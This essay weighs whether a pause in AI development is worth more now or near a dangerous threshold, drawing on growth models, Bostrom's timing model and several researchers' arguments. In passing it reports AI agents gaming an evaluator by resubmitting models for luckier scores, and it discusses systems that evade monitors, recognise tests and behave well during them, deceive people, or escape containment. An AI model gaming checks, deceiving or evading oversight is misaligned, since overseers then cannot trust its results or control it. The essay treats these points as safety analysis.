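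Cotra thinks the most likely failure is that a company under pressure from competitors will put very little of its AI labour on safety. If that labour were equal to 100,000 very capable people, the company might assign only 100 of them to safety. Wiblin, who interviewed her, noted in his summary that no company has committed to a particular share.

Spending on safety would also change. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that more than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money went to salaries, and that in a few years most of it might go to renting AI systems or the chips to run them. The leading company might keep its best model to itself, or computing power might become too expensive for outside groups. Those groups could protect themselves against higher prices by buying chips in advance, or shares that rise with the price of chips.

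### Do the humans still matter?

If AI does most of the safety research at the end, what people do now may hardly count. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, in *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, set out two ways of thinking about this. In the additive model, total research is the human contribution plus the AI contribution:

research = H + A

Suppose that people contribute 600 units and AI contributes 100,000. Ten per cent more human work then raises the total by 60 units, or 0.06%. In the multiplicative model, people direct the AI systems and judge what they produce, so the value of AI labour depends on how well people understand the problem:

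research = H × A

Now ten per cent more human understanding raises the total by ten per cent, however large A becomes. Gietelink Oldenziel suggested that human research experience gained today could be worth ten times as much at crunch time. On this view, an early year of research would be valuable even though AI would do most of the later work.

One commenter doubted that human supervision would stay the bottleneck for long. The commenter thought a lack of methods for overseeing powerful systems well enough to use them safely would hold research back, and that people can work on those methods now. Gietelink Oldenziel answered that nobody can tell how safe such a deployment is without more basic science. Another reader supported the multiplicative model from experience. He had found language models useful only for questions he could almost answer himself, because he couldn't spot wrong answers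 to other questions.

A full version of the argument probably needs both equations. If an easy and reliable test exists, people have little left to supervise, and AI labour adds to the total. But AI labour multiplies the effect of human judgement when good research is hard to tell from bad. A large experiment from 2026 covers the first case.

### The Anthropic experiment

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten known alignment failures to correct, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent the result to a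 separate evaluator. It then read the shared leaderboard and tried again.

Each test measured the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one that a method closed, and the method's score was the geometric mean of these fractions over three to five tests. A method had to improve the model on every test to score above zero. The evaluator also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen.

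For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 for a person.

Chen and colleagues rightly do not treat this as a direct contest. The people submitted an idea once and could not revise it, whereas the agents tested about 150 methods for each failure and kept the best. Taking the highest of many noisy scores also inflates the agents' results. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, so the agents had very little to beat. The researchers see the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents find promising methods in bulk, and people refine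 them.

In one part of the experiment, which bears directly on the multiplicative model, thirty runs started from a human researcher's idea and thirty from a direction the agents chose. The two groups performed about equally well, so human direction added nothing measurable. But the agents in both groups read the same human-written literature, and people had already selected and validated the tests. Most of the human judgement may have gone into that work.

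The team also asked a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to correct all ten failures in an early version of Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it raised the alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. This test is closer to crunch time, when today's systems must help make a stronger successor safe. But it was a single early trial, and the score covers only those ten failures.

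A monitor found cheating in only 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, and none of the 39 produced a method that the team reported. But the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and a system that did try might be much more difficult to catch.

The larger limitation is the choice of tasks. All ten failures already had public tests, but a new or rare failure may have none, which would leave the agents with no way to measure improvement. Chen and colleagues add that harder failures may appear only when an AI system works for days at a time, so each experiment would be slow and expensive. Automation could then help safety research less than capability research, and the gap between the two would widen as the threshold approached.

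### Capacity that follows chips

Even with those limits, AI labour grows differently from a human field. A new safety researcher may need years of training, but when a developer releases a better model, every agent running on it improves at once, and anyone with the money can run more agents. At $4 an hour, $1 billion would pay for 125,000 working years of 2,000 hours each, excluding the cost of chips for experiments. This figure measures how fast such labour could grow rather than what it would achieve, because agents can still do very little safety research without help.

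If headcount in the growth model grows by 21% a year regardless of AI progress, the timing of a pause doesn't matter. But if each year's worth of AI progress also doubles each researcher's output, a one-year pause at a threshold five years away would add about 4.4 times as much research as a one-year pause today. The doubling is only an illustration, since nobody has measured AI's effect on the output of the whole field.

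Pausing the development of stronger models would also stop individual AI agents from getting better, but the number of agents can keep growing for as long as factories make chips, and chips that had been training new models could run safety agents instead. A pause that worked by restricting the chip supply would lose much of this benefit.

Safety research capacity also depends on the share of AI labour that goes to safety. If the company in Cotra's example assigned 50,000 of its 100,000 AI workers to safety instead of 100, it would have 500 times as many safety workers without any advance in capability. A late pause that left only 100 workers on safety would waste most of the AI labour that makes the late year valuable.

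## The case for saving delay until AI is close to dangerous

If the safety field grows 21% a year, that growth alone makes a year of delay worth at most 2.6 times as much at a threshold five years away as it is today. Some supporters of a late pause put the advantage at ten times, because they expect researchers near the threshold to have much better systems to study and to know much more about what they have to make safe. If they are right, a society that uses its only year of delay now gives up most of what that year could achieve.

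### When an early year costs part of a late one

An early slowdown could also shorten the period just before the threshold, because the chips, money and ideas that accumulate during the slowdown (an *overhang*) let developers move faster afterwards. Suppose a slowdown adds a year of research at today's level of AI, but faster progress later removes six months from that final period. If a year of research in that period is worth twice as much as a year now, losing those six months cancels the benefit of the extra year.

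Write f for the part of a year lost near the end, and v for the value of a late year, measured in years at today's level. The slowdown then gains

1 − f · v

which is zero when f is one half and v is 2. If v is 10, losing only five weeks near the end wipes out the gain from a whole year now. If v is 1.4, as it is when half of the field's growth is calendar-driven, the slowdown still helps unless it costs more than eight months later.

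The same arithmetic can make faster progress look good. If someone had built GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in 2010, AI might have reached its early 2023 level by 2018. But developers would already have been paying for very large training runs and would have found the easiest improvements, so further progress would have been slower. Governments and researchers would have had longer to respond to a danger they could see coming. Someone who accepts this can still oppose speeding up AI today, because a year lost now is much closer to the threshold than a year lost in 2010, and so probably worth more.

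Nobody has measured f or v. The case for waiting therefore depends on the reasons for thinking that v is large.

### What changes near the threshold

Like Larsen and colleagues, Stein-Perlman expected in *Slowing AI* that crunch time would bring stronger models to help with safety research, a clearer picture of the dangerous systems and a larger safety field. He also expected governments and AI companies to know more about the danger by then and to be trying to act on it.

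Other items on the list could count against waiting. More people would be trying to influence AI, so each might have less influence. The world could also be much stranger and change much faster, though this might create opportunities to act that don't exist today. Many of the differences also depend on people realising that dangerous AI is close. A researcher can benefit from a better model without knowing how close the threshold is, but a government has to notice the danger before it can respond.

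People who think a year of delay close to dangerous AI is worth ten years of delay now mainly cite better models and a clearer target. Researchers with advanced systems could test ideas that they can now only argue about, and would waste less effort on kinds of AI that nobody ends up building. The factor of ten is a guess. Some people think that most current safety work is worth less than a tenth as much as work done close to a catastrophe, but that the average gap is smaller, presumably because a few current projects are worth far more than the rest. The average matters more for timing a pause, because an extra year gives more time to the good projects as well as the poor ones.

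One objection to waiting is that some research takes years however many people work on it, because researchers have to discard bad theories before they find better ones. Delaying AI by a year early on would give them a head start. Supporters of waiting reply that time alone has rarely been enough in the history of science. Researchers also need evidence to overturn bad theories, and most of the evidence about advanced AI will arrive late.

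This is why some of them think the goal should be to buy end time in particular, rather than "buying time" in general. If the most safety-conscious companies slow down today, they use up a lead that they could have used near the threshold. Standards and agreements that would keep companies from racing each other at the end use up little time now and add time when it is most useful. People who want a late pause can therefore work on these today without wanting AI to slow down yet.

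### Learning from stronger models

Safety researchers also need to test their methods on models so they can see what goes wrong and fix it. A pause leaves them with the models they already have. Critics of the 2023 open letter objected that its proposed pause would have limited researchers to GPT-4 and weaker models, which developers could already get to behave fairly well. More work on those models might have taught researchers little about making stronger ones safe.

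The critics pointed to the years before GPT-3 as an example of safety research without capable models. In those years, researchers worked mostly on theory, philosophical arguments and small experiments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which led much of the theoretical work, has since said its efforts failed. Progress looked much better once researchers had large language models to work on. OpenAI and Anthropic turned these models into usable assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer.

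The field was tiny before 2020, so its poor results may have had as much to do with the number of researchers as with the weakness of the models. At least some work on weak systems has also carried over to much stronger ones. For example, researchers first showed that learning from human feedback worked for modern neural networks in 2017, on Atari games and simulated robots.

A pause also removes less feedback if researchers still have a lot to learn from existing models. A ban on training stronger models would not stop experiments on the ones companies already have. In 2026 these models can do parts of safety research, so a pause today would leave researchers with far better models to study than a pause in 2023 would have. Researchers might not run out of things to learn from them in one year but might in ten, so the need for feedback is a stronger argument against a long early pause than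 against a one-year early pause.

The speed of AI progress after a pause also matters. If each new model is only a little stronger than the last, researchers can use a well-tested model to help check its successor. If an overhang causes a sudden jump, they have less time to find and correct mistakes. In that case, an early pause could harm the feedback researchers get both during the pause and after it.

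### A model of a pause after AGI arrives

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) turns the preference for late delay into a mathematical model. He asks how long people alive today should want to wait before anyone deploys artificial general intelligence (AGI) on a large scale. He doesn't define AGI exactly, but he has in mind AI that could cure most diseases and reverse ageing. Waiting gives researchers time to reduce the chance that deploying it kills everyone, but people keep dying of other causes meanwhile.

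Phase 1 of the model is the time before AGI exists. Researchers can study weaker systems and develop theories, but they don't know exactly how AGI will work, so Bostrom expects moderate progress. Phase 2 runs from the moment AGI is technically ready until its launch. Researchers can run the real system under controlled conditions, look for the ways it fails and use its abilities to speed up their own work. He calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall". Progress then slows because researchers solve the easiest problems first, so he divides phase 2 into four parts, in which progress is very fast, fast, moderate and finally very slow.

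Each part has a length and a yearly percentage by which safety research cuts the risk. If the yearly cut is g₁ for t₁ years, g₂ for t₂ years and so on, then

risk at launch = starting risk × (1 − g₁)^t₁ × (1 − g₂)^t₂ × …

The starting risk is the chance of catastrophe if somebody could launch AGI today. Bostrom works through eight scenarios, which differ only in the length of phase 1 (0, 5, 10 or 20 years) and the yearly cut in risk during phases 1 and 2c (5% or 10%). The table shows his fourth scenario with a starting risk of 50%.

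| Phase | Length | Yearly cut in risk | Risk at the end of the phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (before AGI) | 5 years | 10% | 29.5% |
| 2a | 0.3 years | 70% | 20.6% |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% | 15.4% |
| 2c | 5 years | 10% | 9.1% |
| 2d | no limit | 2% | keeps falling slowly |

In this case the best pause lasts 1.3 years, to the end of phase 2b. The case assumes that one person in 40 dies each year before AGI and one in 1,400 after a successful launch, which is roughly the current rate for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. It also assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good, that people value benefits 3% less for each year they have to wait, and that they are mildly averse to risk. If we ignore risk aversion, a year of waiting in phase 2 is about as bad as three extra percentage points of risk.

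Phase 2a removes nearly nine percentage points of risk in less than four months, and phase 2b removes about five in a year, so both are worth the wait. The first year of phase 2c would remove only 1.5 points, so launching is better than waiting.

The best pause in this scenario is 3.6 months if the starting risk is 20%, and three years if it is 80%. Bostrom calculates the best pause for seven starting risks in each of the eight scenarios, which makes 56 combinations. In 43 of them the best pause is 1.3 years or less, including 12 where it is best not to pause. The longest is 6.3 years.

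### Where a single year does most

Bostrom considers how long to wait in total, but his rates can also be used to compare different times for a single year of delay. In the scenario above, launching with no pause carries a risk of 29.5%. An extra year before AGI arrives lowers this to 26.6%, while a year's pause immediately after it arrives lowers it to 16.8%, a reduction more than four times as large.

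It would take 5.3 years of phase 1 research to cut the risk as much as the late year does if each phase 1 year cuts it by 10%, and 11 years if each cuts it by 5%. Some of these scenarios therefore assume from the start that a late year is worth about ten of today's.

The advantage of a late pause also lasts only 1.3 years. Phase 2c has the same rate as phase 1, so a society that already expects to pause for 1.3 years after AGI arrives gains as much from an extra early year as from an extra late one. After 6.3 years of pausing, the early year is worth more, because progress in phase 2d is so slow. Someone who accepts these rates should want to secure a little over a year of late pause, but has no reason to save more delay than that.

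### Why the model favours hurrying to AGI

Bostrom finds that when people can also choose how soon AGI arrives, they should often speed up its development and then pause before launch. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the scenario above, the best launch date is about four years from now, 11.3 months before AGI would have arrived by default.

Hurrying raises the risk at launch to about 19.5%, compared with 15.4% if AGI arrives in year five as expected and a pause of 1.3 years follows. In the model, the benefit of launching more than two years sooner outweighs the extra four percentage points of risk, because an earlier launch saves lives and brings the benefits forward. A society that wanted only the safest launch would approach AGI more slowly and also pause late.

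Several readers who discussed *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong objected that this way of counting considers only the length and quality of the lives of people now alive. They said these people may also care whether their children live happily and whether humanity survives at all. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the view as his overall position, but that it could be part of a more complex one. He had also planned an analysis of how to minimise the risk of extinction, but left it for later work.

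One reader tested how much this choice matters in a simpler version of the model, where safety progress has a constant speed. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is eight months, and people can then expect about 1,120 more years of life. If they were willing to give up a tenth of those years for the sake of future generations, they would wait 11 years, which would cut the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%. Even a modest concern for future generations therefore makes the best wait much longer. It does not change how an early year of delay compares with a late one, because the rates of safety progress do not depend on whose lives are counted.

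The best length of a late pause also depends on how AI affects the death rate before launch. If medicine had cut yearly deaths to one in 1,400 people by the time AGI was ready, the best pause in the 50% example would rise from 1.3 years to 6.1. In reply to a reader, Bostrom suggested that AI short of AGI might speed up such medicine, which would be another reason to pause as late as possible. But near-AGI systems might help people make biological weapons or start wars. If the death rate doubled, the best pause for a starting risk of 80% would fall from three years to 1.3.

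### Letting tests decide how long to wait

So far the model assumes that people know the risk. In another version, they know only that the starting risk is one of seven equally likely values from 1% to 99%. Once AGI is ready, researchers run a safety test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. The system's chance of failing each test equals its current risk. After each test, the decision-makers revise their estimate of the risk and choose whether to launch or keep working.

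A single pass on these tests is weak evidence of safety, because a system with a 20% risk passes four times out of five, but a very dangerous system will usually fail repeatedly. In the fourth scenario, the best fixed pause without tests is 1.5 years, with an average launch risk of 15.1%. With tests, the average pause is three years and the average launch risk is 11.5%. The pause with tests averages under five months if the starting risk was 1%, and 5.6 years if it was 99%.

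Tests can also shorten the wait. In the second scenario, where AGI is available immediately, they reduce the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2. The average launch risk rises from 15.4% to 16.9%, but the result is still better by the model's standard because people wait less for systems that seem safe.

A late pause lets researchers test the system itself, which they can't do in an early pause because it doesn't exist yet. But Bostrom points out that tests help only if decision-makers will act on the results. His tests also work only if dangerous systems fail them more often than safe ones do, which wouldn't be true if a dangerous system could recognise a test and behave well until it was over.

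### How much of the burst is assumed

Bostrom explains why he expects rapid progress after AGI arrives, but he could not base the yearly cuts of 70% and 25% on measurements, because researchers have not yet had an AGI system to study. He advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

The assumed lengths of the phases strongly affect the results. Of the 44 combinations in which some pause is best, 32 have a pause of exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which is when phases 2a, 2b and 2c end. The finding that a late pause should last months or a few years therefore largely follows from the assumption that fast progress lasts that long.

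A smaller burst would also greatly reduce the value of waiting. If the yearly cuts in phases 2a and 2b were half as large, a late year would equal 2.1 years of phase 1 research instead of 5.3. The burst could easily be that small if the company that built the system let few outsiders study it, or if researchers needed months to learn how to test it. The burst could also be larger than he assumes if AGI could do most of the safety research itself.

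The model also assumes that a catastrophe can happen only at launch. A real system might do serious harm while researchers are still studying it, for instance by escaping the computers that held it. Bostrom accepts that there may be no single moment of launch, but thinks the main considerations would carry over to a more gradual process. It seems less certain that they would carry over for the pause itself, since each month of phase 2 might add risk as well as remove it, as in Gan's model.

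### Headcount, tools and targets

People who say a late year is worth two or ten of today's years often don't make clear whether they are counting the growth of the safety field. If they are, part of that multiple comes from having more researchers. The table shows how much more productive each researcher would have to become to make up the rest, assuming 21% growth and a threshold five years away.

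| What drives growth in headcount | Value of a late year from headcount alone | Productivity needed for a factor of 2 | Productivity needed for a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The calendar only | 1.0 times | 2.0 times | 10 times |
| Half calendar, half capability | 1.4 times | 1.4 times | 6.9 times |
| Capability only | 2.6 times | no increase | 3.9 times |

A factor of two is easy to believe, because in the mixed case each researcher would have to become only 40% more productive over five years. A factor of ten would require each researcher to become roughly four times as productive, even in the most favourable case. That could happen if better models doubled what each researcher could do and a clearer target doubled the share of the work that turned out to matter. Neither seems far-fetched, but nobody has measured either across the field.

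The case for waiting also depends on whether these improvements come gradually or all at once. If the value of a year grows at a steady rate from one to ten over the five years, a pause that comes a year too early is still worth 6.3 of today's years. A cautious society could then stop well short of the threshold and keep most of the benefit. In Bostrom's model, a pause just before AGI arrives is worth no more than a pause today, because the burst begins only when researchers have the system. To get the benefit, a society would have to let developers build the dangerous system first, then rely on them to contain it while they studied it.

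## The case for slowing early

To get the burst of safety research that Bostrom expects, somebody has to build the dangerous system and then hold back from using it. Katja Grace doubts that a society can rely on stopping so late. In her 2026 post on pausing as soon as possible, she goes through four reasons she often hears for waiting:

- A pause at the last possible moment would give safety researchers the most advanced AI to work with. Grace replies that nobody can stop AI at a precise moment, because a stop takes time to arrange and AI keeps advancing meanwhile.
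- Society has a limited amount of "pausing credit", perhaps a few months' worth, and should keep it until it matters. Grace thinks a first pause would make a second one much more likely.
- If AI turned out not to be in a dangerous state during the pause, the public might turn against safety measures. Grace thinks the public already dislikes AI but feels powerless, and would become more active after seeing institutions change its course.
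- Today's models aren't dangerous. Grace answers that some already seem somewhat dangerous, that nobody can tell how dangerous the new ones are, and that waiting until everyone is confident would mean starting very late.

Grace claims only that her replies are at least as likely to be true as the reasons for waiting. All four replies are about politics and knowing when to stop. Someone could accept them all and still believe that a year of delay late in AI development, if society managed to get it, would produce several times as much research as a year of delay now. Some readers also asked what "pause now" would mean in practice, since a cap on training runs and a ban on new data centres would have different effects.

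One argument for stopping early is that AI good enough to speed up safety research can also speed up capabilities work, as Dickens (2026) points out in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*. Such AI would probably help capabilities more, because progress there is easier to measure. Secret research during a pause would also be much harder to catch if one person in a garage with a strong model could do what used to take a team of PhDs.

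If secret work continues at half the usual speed during a twelve-month late pause, the pause delays the threshold by only six months, and a late year that would have been worth two of today's is worth only one. Dickens sees one possible benefit of waiting, which is that if AI starts taking people's jobs, public anger might outweigh the money to be made by continuing. But he also notes that by the time governments are ready to pause, "as soon as possible" may already mean human-level AI.

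### Research that more people cannot speed up

A larger field makes a late year of delay more valuable only if the extra people can get more done. They can't speed up *serial research*, in which each step depends on the one before. A theory that needs ten steps of a year each takes ten years whether the field has 600 people or 6,000. If the threshold is five years away, researchers will finish five steps without a pause and six with a one-year pause, whether the pause comes early or late.

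When research is serial, the late year's larger headcount is therefore no advantage, and the two years are worth the same. This makes an early slowdown less risky, because it still produces a net gain unless it leads to the loss of a full year later.

Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used a similar example in *A note about differential technological development* (2022) to criticise safety researchers who also advance AI capabilities. In it, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 can be split up among many people, such as 180 people working for five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people help. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is fatal even if researchers get all 900 divisible years done in exchange, because the four long pieces would still be a year short.

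The same numbers apply to a delay. If AGI is 24 years away, a one-year delay is just enough, whether it comes in the first year or the last, provided that researchers start all four long pieces immediately. If AGI is 26 years away and they start two years late, they run out of time, just as they would if AGI arrived two years sooner. The example strongly supports starting theoretical work early and not speeding AI up, but it is much less informative about when to take a delay.

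Soares argues that a late influx of scientists and money wouldn't be enough to solve alignment, and he doubts it will come. He was answering people who expect alignment to become easier at "the brink", when there may be few calendar years left but a great many researcher-years. They think the best scientists will take up the problem once a misaligned system is in front of them, and that plenty of money will follow. In his view, discoveries like general relativity need someone to withdraw for years and rework the basic concepts. Sometimes a field also needs a new generation, who have learned the old concepts well enough to see what is wrong with them and are young enough to replace them. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years at the brink will be too short, however many people work on it.

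People disagree about how much alignment work is serial. Soares puts the theory of minds at the serial end, the study of how existing systems behave at the parallel end, and much current work in between. One reader objected that all his examples come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering goes faster with more people, as it does in wartime. Another replied that a project can use large numbers of engineers only once somebody knows roughly what to build, and that alignment hasn't reached that stage.

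A third reader questioned whether developers need a complete theory. They might instead get by with practical methods that are good enough for the next system, then use that system to help improve the methods for the one after. This work would also be serial, but each step would need a stronger model, so a pause in AI development would interrupt it.

Supporters of waiting think that theory also depends on stronger models. Suppose each of the ten steps needs a year of thought and a result that researchers can get only from a sufficiently capable model. If researchers have already learned all they can from today's models, a pause now adds no steps. A one-year pause at the threshold adds one, as long as researchers still have something to learn from the newest models. But if today's models can still provide the results for three more steps, a one-year pause now adds one step, and a ten-year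 pause adds only three.

Today's field is probably closer to the second case. A reader of an essay by AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes considered what would have happened if machine learning had stayed at its 2007 level for 50 years. The reader thought that alignment research would eventually have stalled, but that the field was still very far from any such limit. Models have become much more capable since then, so researchers now have even more to study.

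### Work left for the end

*“Endgame Safety” for AGI* (2023) is about the safety work that people do in the last moments before powerful AI could get irreversibly out of control, or even after that. Some of this work can't happen sooner. For example, nobody can check what a bug in each line of an AGI's code would do until the code exists. Byrnes accepts this, but he objects to the argument that money and people should move from today's research to the endgame because researchers will know more by then.

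Researchers during a late pause would know more, but they would also be in a hurry, because someone less careful might deploy AGI first. Hiring would have limited effect, because employers would soon run out of candidates who knew the subject and would have to train the rest. Any complicated software that the safety plan required would take time to design and debug. People can also take years to accept even a correct idea. Scientists accepted evolution and plate tectonics only gradually, and Byrnes thinks their acceptance partly depended on stubborn opponents dying.

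He also warns that researchers can see a failure clearly and still not know how to correct it. They might have a near-AGI system that reliably deceives people, and respond with training that only makes it better at avoiding detection. Or they might realise that the whole design is wrong when there is no time left to start again. This is a reason to doubt the size of Bostrom's burst, since access to the real system might help researchers find faults more than correct them.

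Most of Byrnes's reasons support early work, which a society can do without slowing AI. Toby Ord's 2014 article for the Global Priorities Project similarly recommended putting more effort over the following decade into choosing the field's direction, improving its abilities and helping it grow, because such work is worth more when done early. If a safety tool takes three years to build and the threshold is five years away, developers need to start within two years. If the tool takes six years, they need a year of delay, which a late pause would also provide.

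Two of his points do apply to early delay. First, delaying AGI is already hard and will probably be harder in the endgame, when many powerful actors think they could reach it with a sprint. Second, early findings can influence which kind of AI developers build, but a safer approach has little chance of catching up once another is nearly finished. An early slowdown would give developers longer to choose, whereas a pause just before the threshold would come after they had invested nearly everything in a single approach.

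Byrnes is equally critical of people who want to reach the endgame sooner so that the most useful research can begin. He compares this to having every safety researcher hibernate for some years and then go back to work. Working through those years and then doing the endgame research as well would clearly be better.

The comparison works only if the endgame lasts equally long in both cases, and some of Byrnes's opponents dispute this. They say that if AGI came sooner, the overhang of chips would be smaller and AI would improve more gradually at the end. Byrnes considered this argument fragile because it depends on guessing which shortage will be the last to hold AI back. He also thought there were already more than enough chips for a sudden jump once someone knew how to build AGI.

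A commenter wanted the endgame to come sooner for a different reason, which was who would be in the lead. At the time, three companies had the most powerful models, and one of them, Anthropic, focused largely on safety. If AI began to automate research immediately, perhaps a third of that research would go to safety. After two more years, there might be eight such companies, and the share could fall to an eighth. AI systems would then have to do 2.7 times as much research in total to produce the same amount of safety research. The commenter's numbers were only illustrative, but the drawback is real for any slowdown that lets less careful developers catch up.

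### A larger field at the start of crunch time

An early delay postpones every later stage of AI, while a late pause postpones only the threshold. This matters for anything that must be ready before the threshold, such as laws, inspectors, or people trained to judge AI systems' work. In the five-year example, suppose crunch time is the last year's worth of progress before the threshold. The table shows the state of the safety field when crunch time begins.

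| Timing of the one-year pause and cause of growth | Researchers at the start of crunch time | Researcher-years of work done by then |
|---|---|---|
| At the threshold, any cause of growth | 1,286 | 3,600 |
| Now, capability only | 1,286 | 4,200 |
| Now, half calendar, half capability | 1,415 | 4,589 |
| Now, calendar only | 1,556 | 5,016 |

If the safety field grows with calendar time, both plans produce the same total research by the threshold. But with an early pause, the field enters crunch time with 21% more people and 39% more work already done than with a late pause. A late pause makes up the difference only at the very end, which is too late for an inspector who should have started a year earlier. If the field grows with AI capabilities instead, an early pause adds 600 researcher-years of work before crunch time but no extra people.

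Some preparation takes much longer than a year. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Its examples of slow preparation include reaching out to school and university students, supporting junior politicians who may rise to senior posts, and building up an AI safety field in China. Very little of this would pay off by 2027. Donors would also struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully by then, because there would be too little time to start new projects and train people to run them.

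The effective altruism community, which supplies much of the safety field's money and many of its people, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. If that continued, the eight years from 2027 to 2035 would multiply its resources by between 2.1 and six, while a one-year delay would multiply them by only 1.10 to 1.25. The benefits of long timelines are therefore a poor guide to the benefits of a one-year delay, even if all the growth comes from the passage of time.

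Forethought is also comparing worlds where AI research is automated at different times, rather than a world that delays AI with one that doesn't. If AI research remains unautomated until 2045, it will probably be because AI was hard to build, and Forethought expects progress after automation to be slower in that case. Slower progress would give institutions more warning and more time to use AI systems that people can still control. A government-ordered pause would provide the extra years for training people and building institutions, but it wouldn't make AI harder to build, so progress afterwards could be just as fast, or faster if there was an overhang.

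The word "leverage" in the title can also confuse readers. It means how much good an additional person or donation can do, which can fall as the world gets safer. Forethought lists a shortage of great opportunities as a disadvantage of longer timelines, partly because governments and other donors would already be spending heavily on the problem. That spending would leave individual donors less able to make a difference, but it would be good for the society deciding whether to slow AI down.

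Other disadvantages would affect everyone. Forethought thinks longer timelines would make Chinese developers more likely to lead, and that this would be worse for the future because power would be more concentrated if China won. Each additional year before superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could also add a risk of engineered pandemics or war between great powers.

Forethought roughly estimates that, if AI doesn't take over, the future would be 30–50% more valuable with automation in 2035 than in 2027, and 55–90% more valuable than with automation in 2045. It says it could easily have ranked 2027 first if it had done the exercise on a different day. These figures can't settle whether a one-year delay is worthwhile, but they give a reason to doubt that more delay is always better.

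### A stop with no end date

If a problem takes 15 years to solve, a one-year delay will probably be too short whenever it comes. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, therefore wants to stop AI immediately. He helped set up one of the first government institutes for studying the risks of advanced AI, in the United Kingdom, and later founded Evitable, an organisation that campaigns against the race to superintelligence. In *Stop AI*, he calls for "an indefinite global pause" and says that some plans for staying in control of increasingly powerful AI might work, but nobody can count on any of them.

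Krueger accepts that the United States could pause alone sooner than it could reach an agreement with China. But a pause by one country lasts only until others catch up, which gives researchers a few months or, if they are lucky, a few years. He doesn't think anyone can count on solving the problem in that time, because people don't know everything that needs solving. Alignment may not be enough, because AI that did what its owners wanted could still put people out of work or concentrate power in a few hands.

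This is as much an argument against a short late pause as against a short early one. If the goal is a stop with no end date, there is no fixed amount of delay to save for later, so there is no risk of using it too soon. A longer stop would also allow more research. Even if the field stayed at today's 600 safety researchers, it would do 6,000 researcher-years of work in ten years, compared with 5,016 for a growing field in five years without a pause. If the field kept growing by 21% a year during the stop, it would do about 18,000 in those ten years. Serial research would benefit most because it is limited mainly by time.

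Others have reached similar conclusions. In 2023, *We're Not Ready* favoured a worldwide pause because it put the chance of transformative AI within a few years at more than 10%, and that would be too soon to prepare properly. Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky have since proposed a treaty with no end date. According to Bostrom, they still seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with the help of a team of genetically engineered geniuses. A reader of Soares's 2022 essay thought much more intelligent adults could exist within 30 years. This work is also serial, because children take years to grow up however many people work on the project.

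A stop this long would have to be very hard to evade. Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* reports that Krueger wants enforceable international limits on AI capabilities and thinks ending production of advanced AI chips would be the most robust method. One reader of his essay called this untenable and feared that dismantling the chip industry could leave society unable to advance technologically.

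Other critics of a pause fear that it would unintentionally become permanent. They cite nuclear power, where they think regulators had strong incentives to prevent accidents and none to let anyone build plants. Even a regulator that wanted to end the pause could lack evidence that resuming was safe, because researchers might be unable to test their safety methods without the stronger models that the pause prohibits.

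## The case for building the means to stop now and slowing by stages

A regulator is less likely to get stuck with a permanent ban if the law specifies in advance what evidence would let work resume. Some people also doubt that a society has to choose between pausing now and pausing later. They want it to immediately build the ability to stop, and to use more of that ability as AI becomes more dangerous.

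### Brakes before braking

The fullest argument for this is *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote it in a personal capacity. He argues that humanity will lose control of AI if developers don't have enough time at each stage to make the next generation safe. In his view, people who accept that developers might run short of time but still reject any slowdown are planning to die in the cases where only a slowdown would save them.

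He calls the preparations "building the brakes". They are easier to agree on than an immediate pause, because people who disagree about how dangerous current models are can still accept that a stop might become necessary. Supporters of a late pause need these preparations too, because a treaty and its inspectors could take years to set up.

Carlsmith thinks it is misleading to picture a single pause in which researchers make a lot of progress before the race resumes unchanged. He prefers limits that apply at every new level of AI capability, much like some companies' policies of requiring stricter safeguards for more capable AI. Developers would have to meet a safety standard before each step, and the standard could change if, for example, an unapproved project was catching up.

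Carlsmith objects to keeping a pause in place until there is a formal proof of safety or an overwhelming consensus, as some advocates would, because waiting also does harm. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the risk of some other existential catastrophe at roughly 0.1% a year. On those figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and one percentage point. In Bostrom's example, the cut had to be about three points, partly because Bostrom assumed a death rate more than three times as high, which Carlsmith thinks is wrong. Carlsmith expects that a well-coordinated world would hold back superintelligence for several years.

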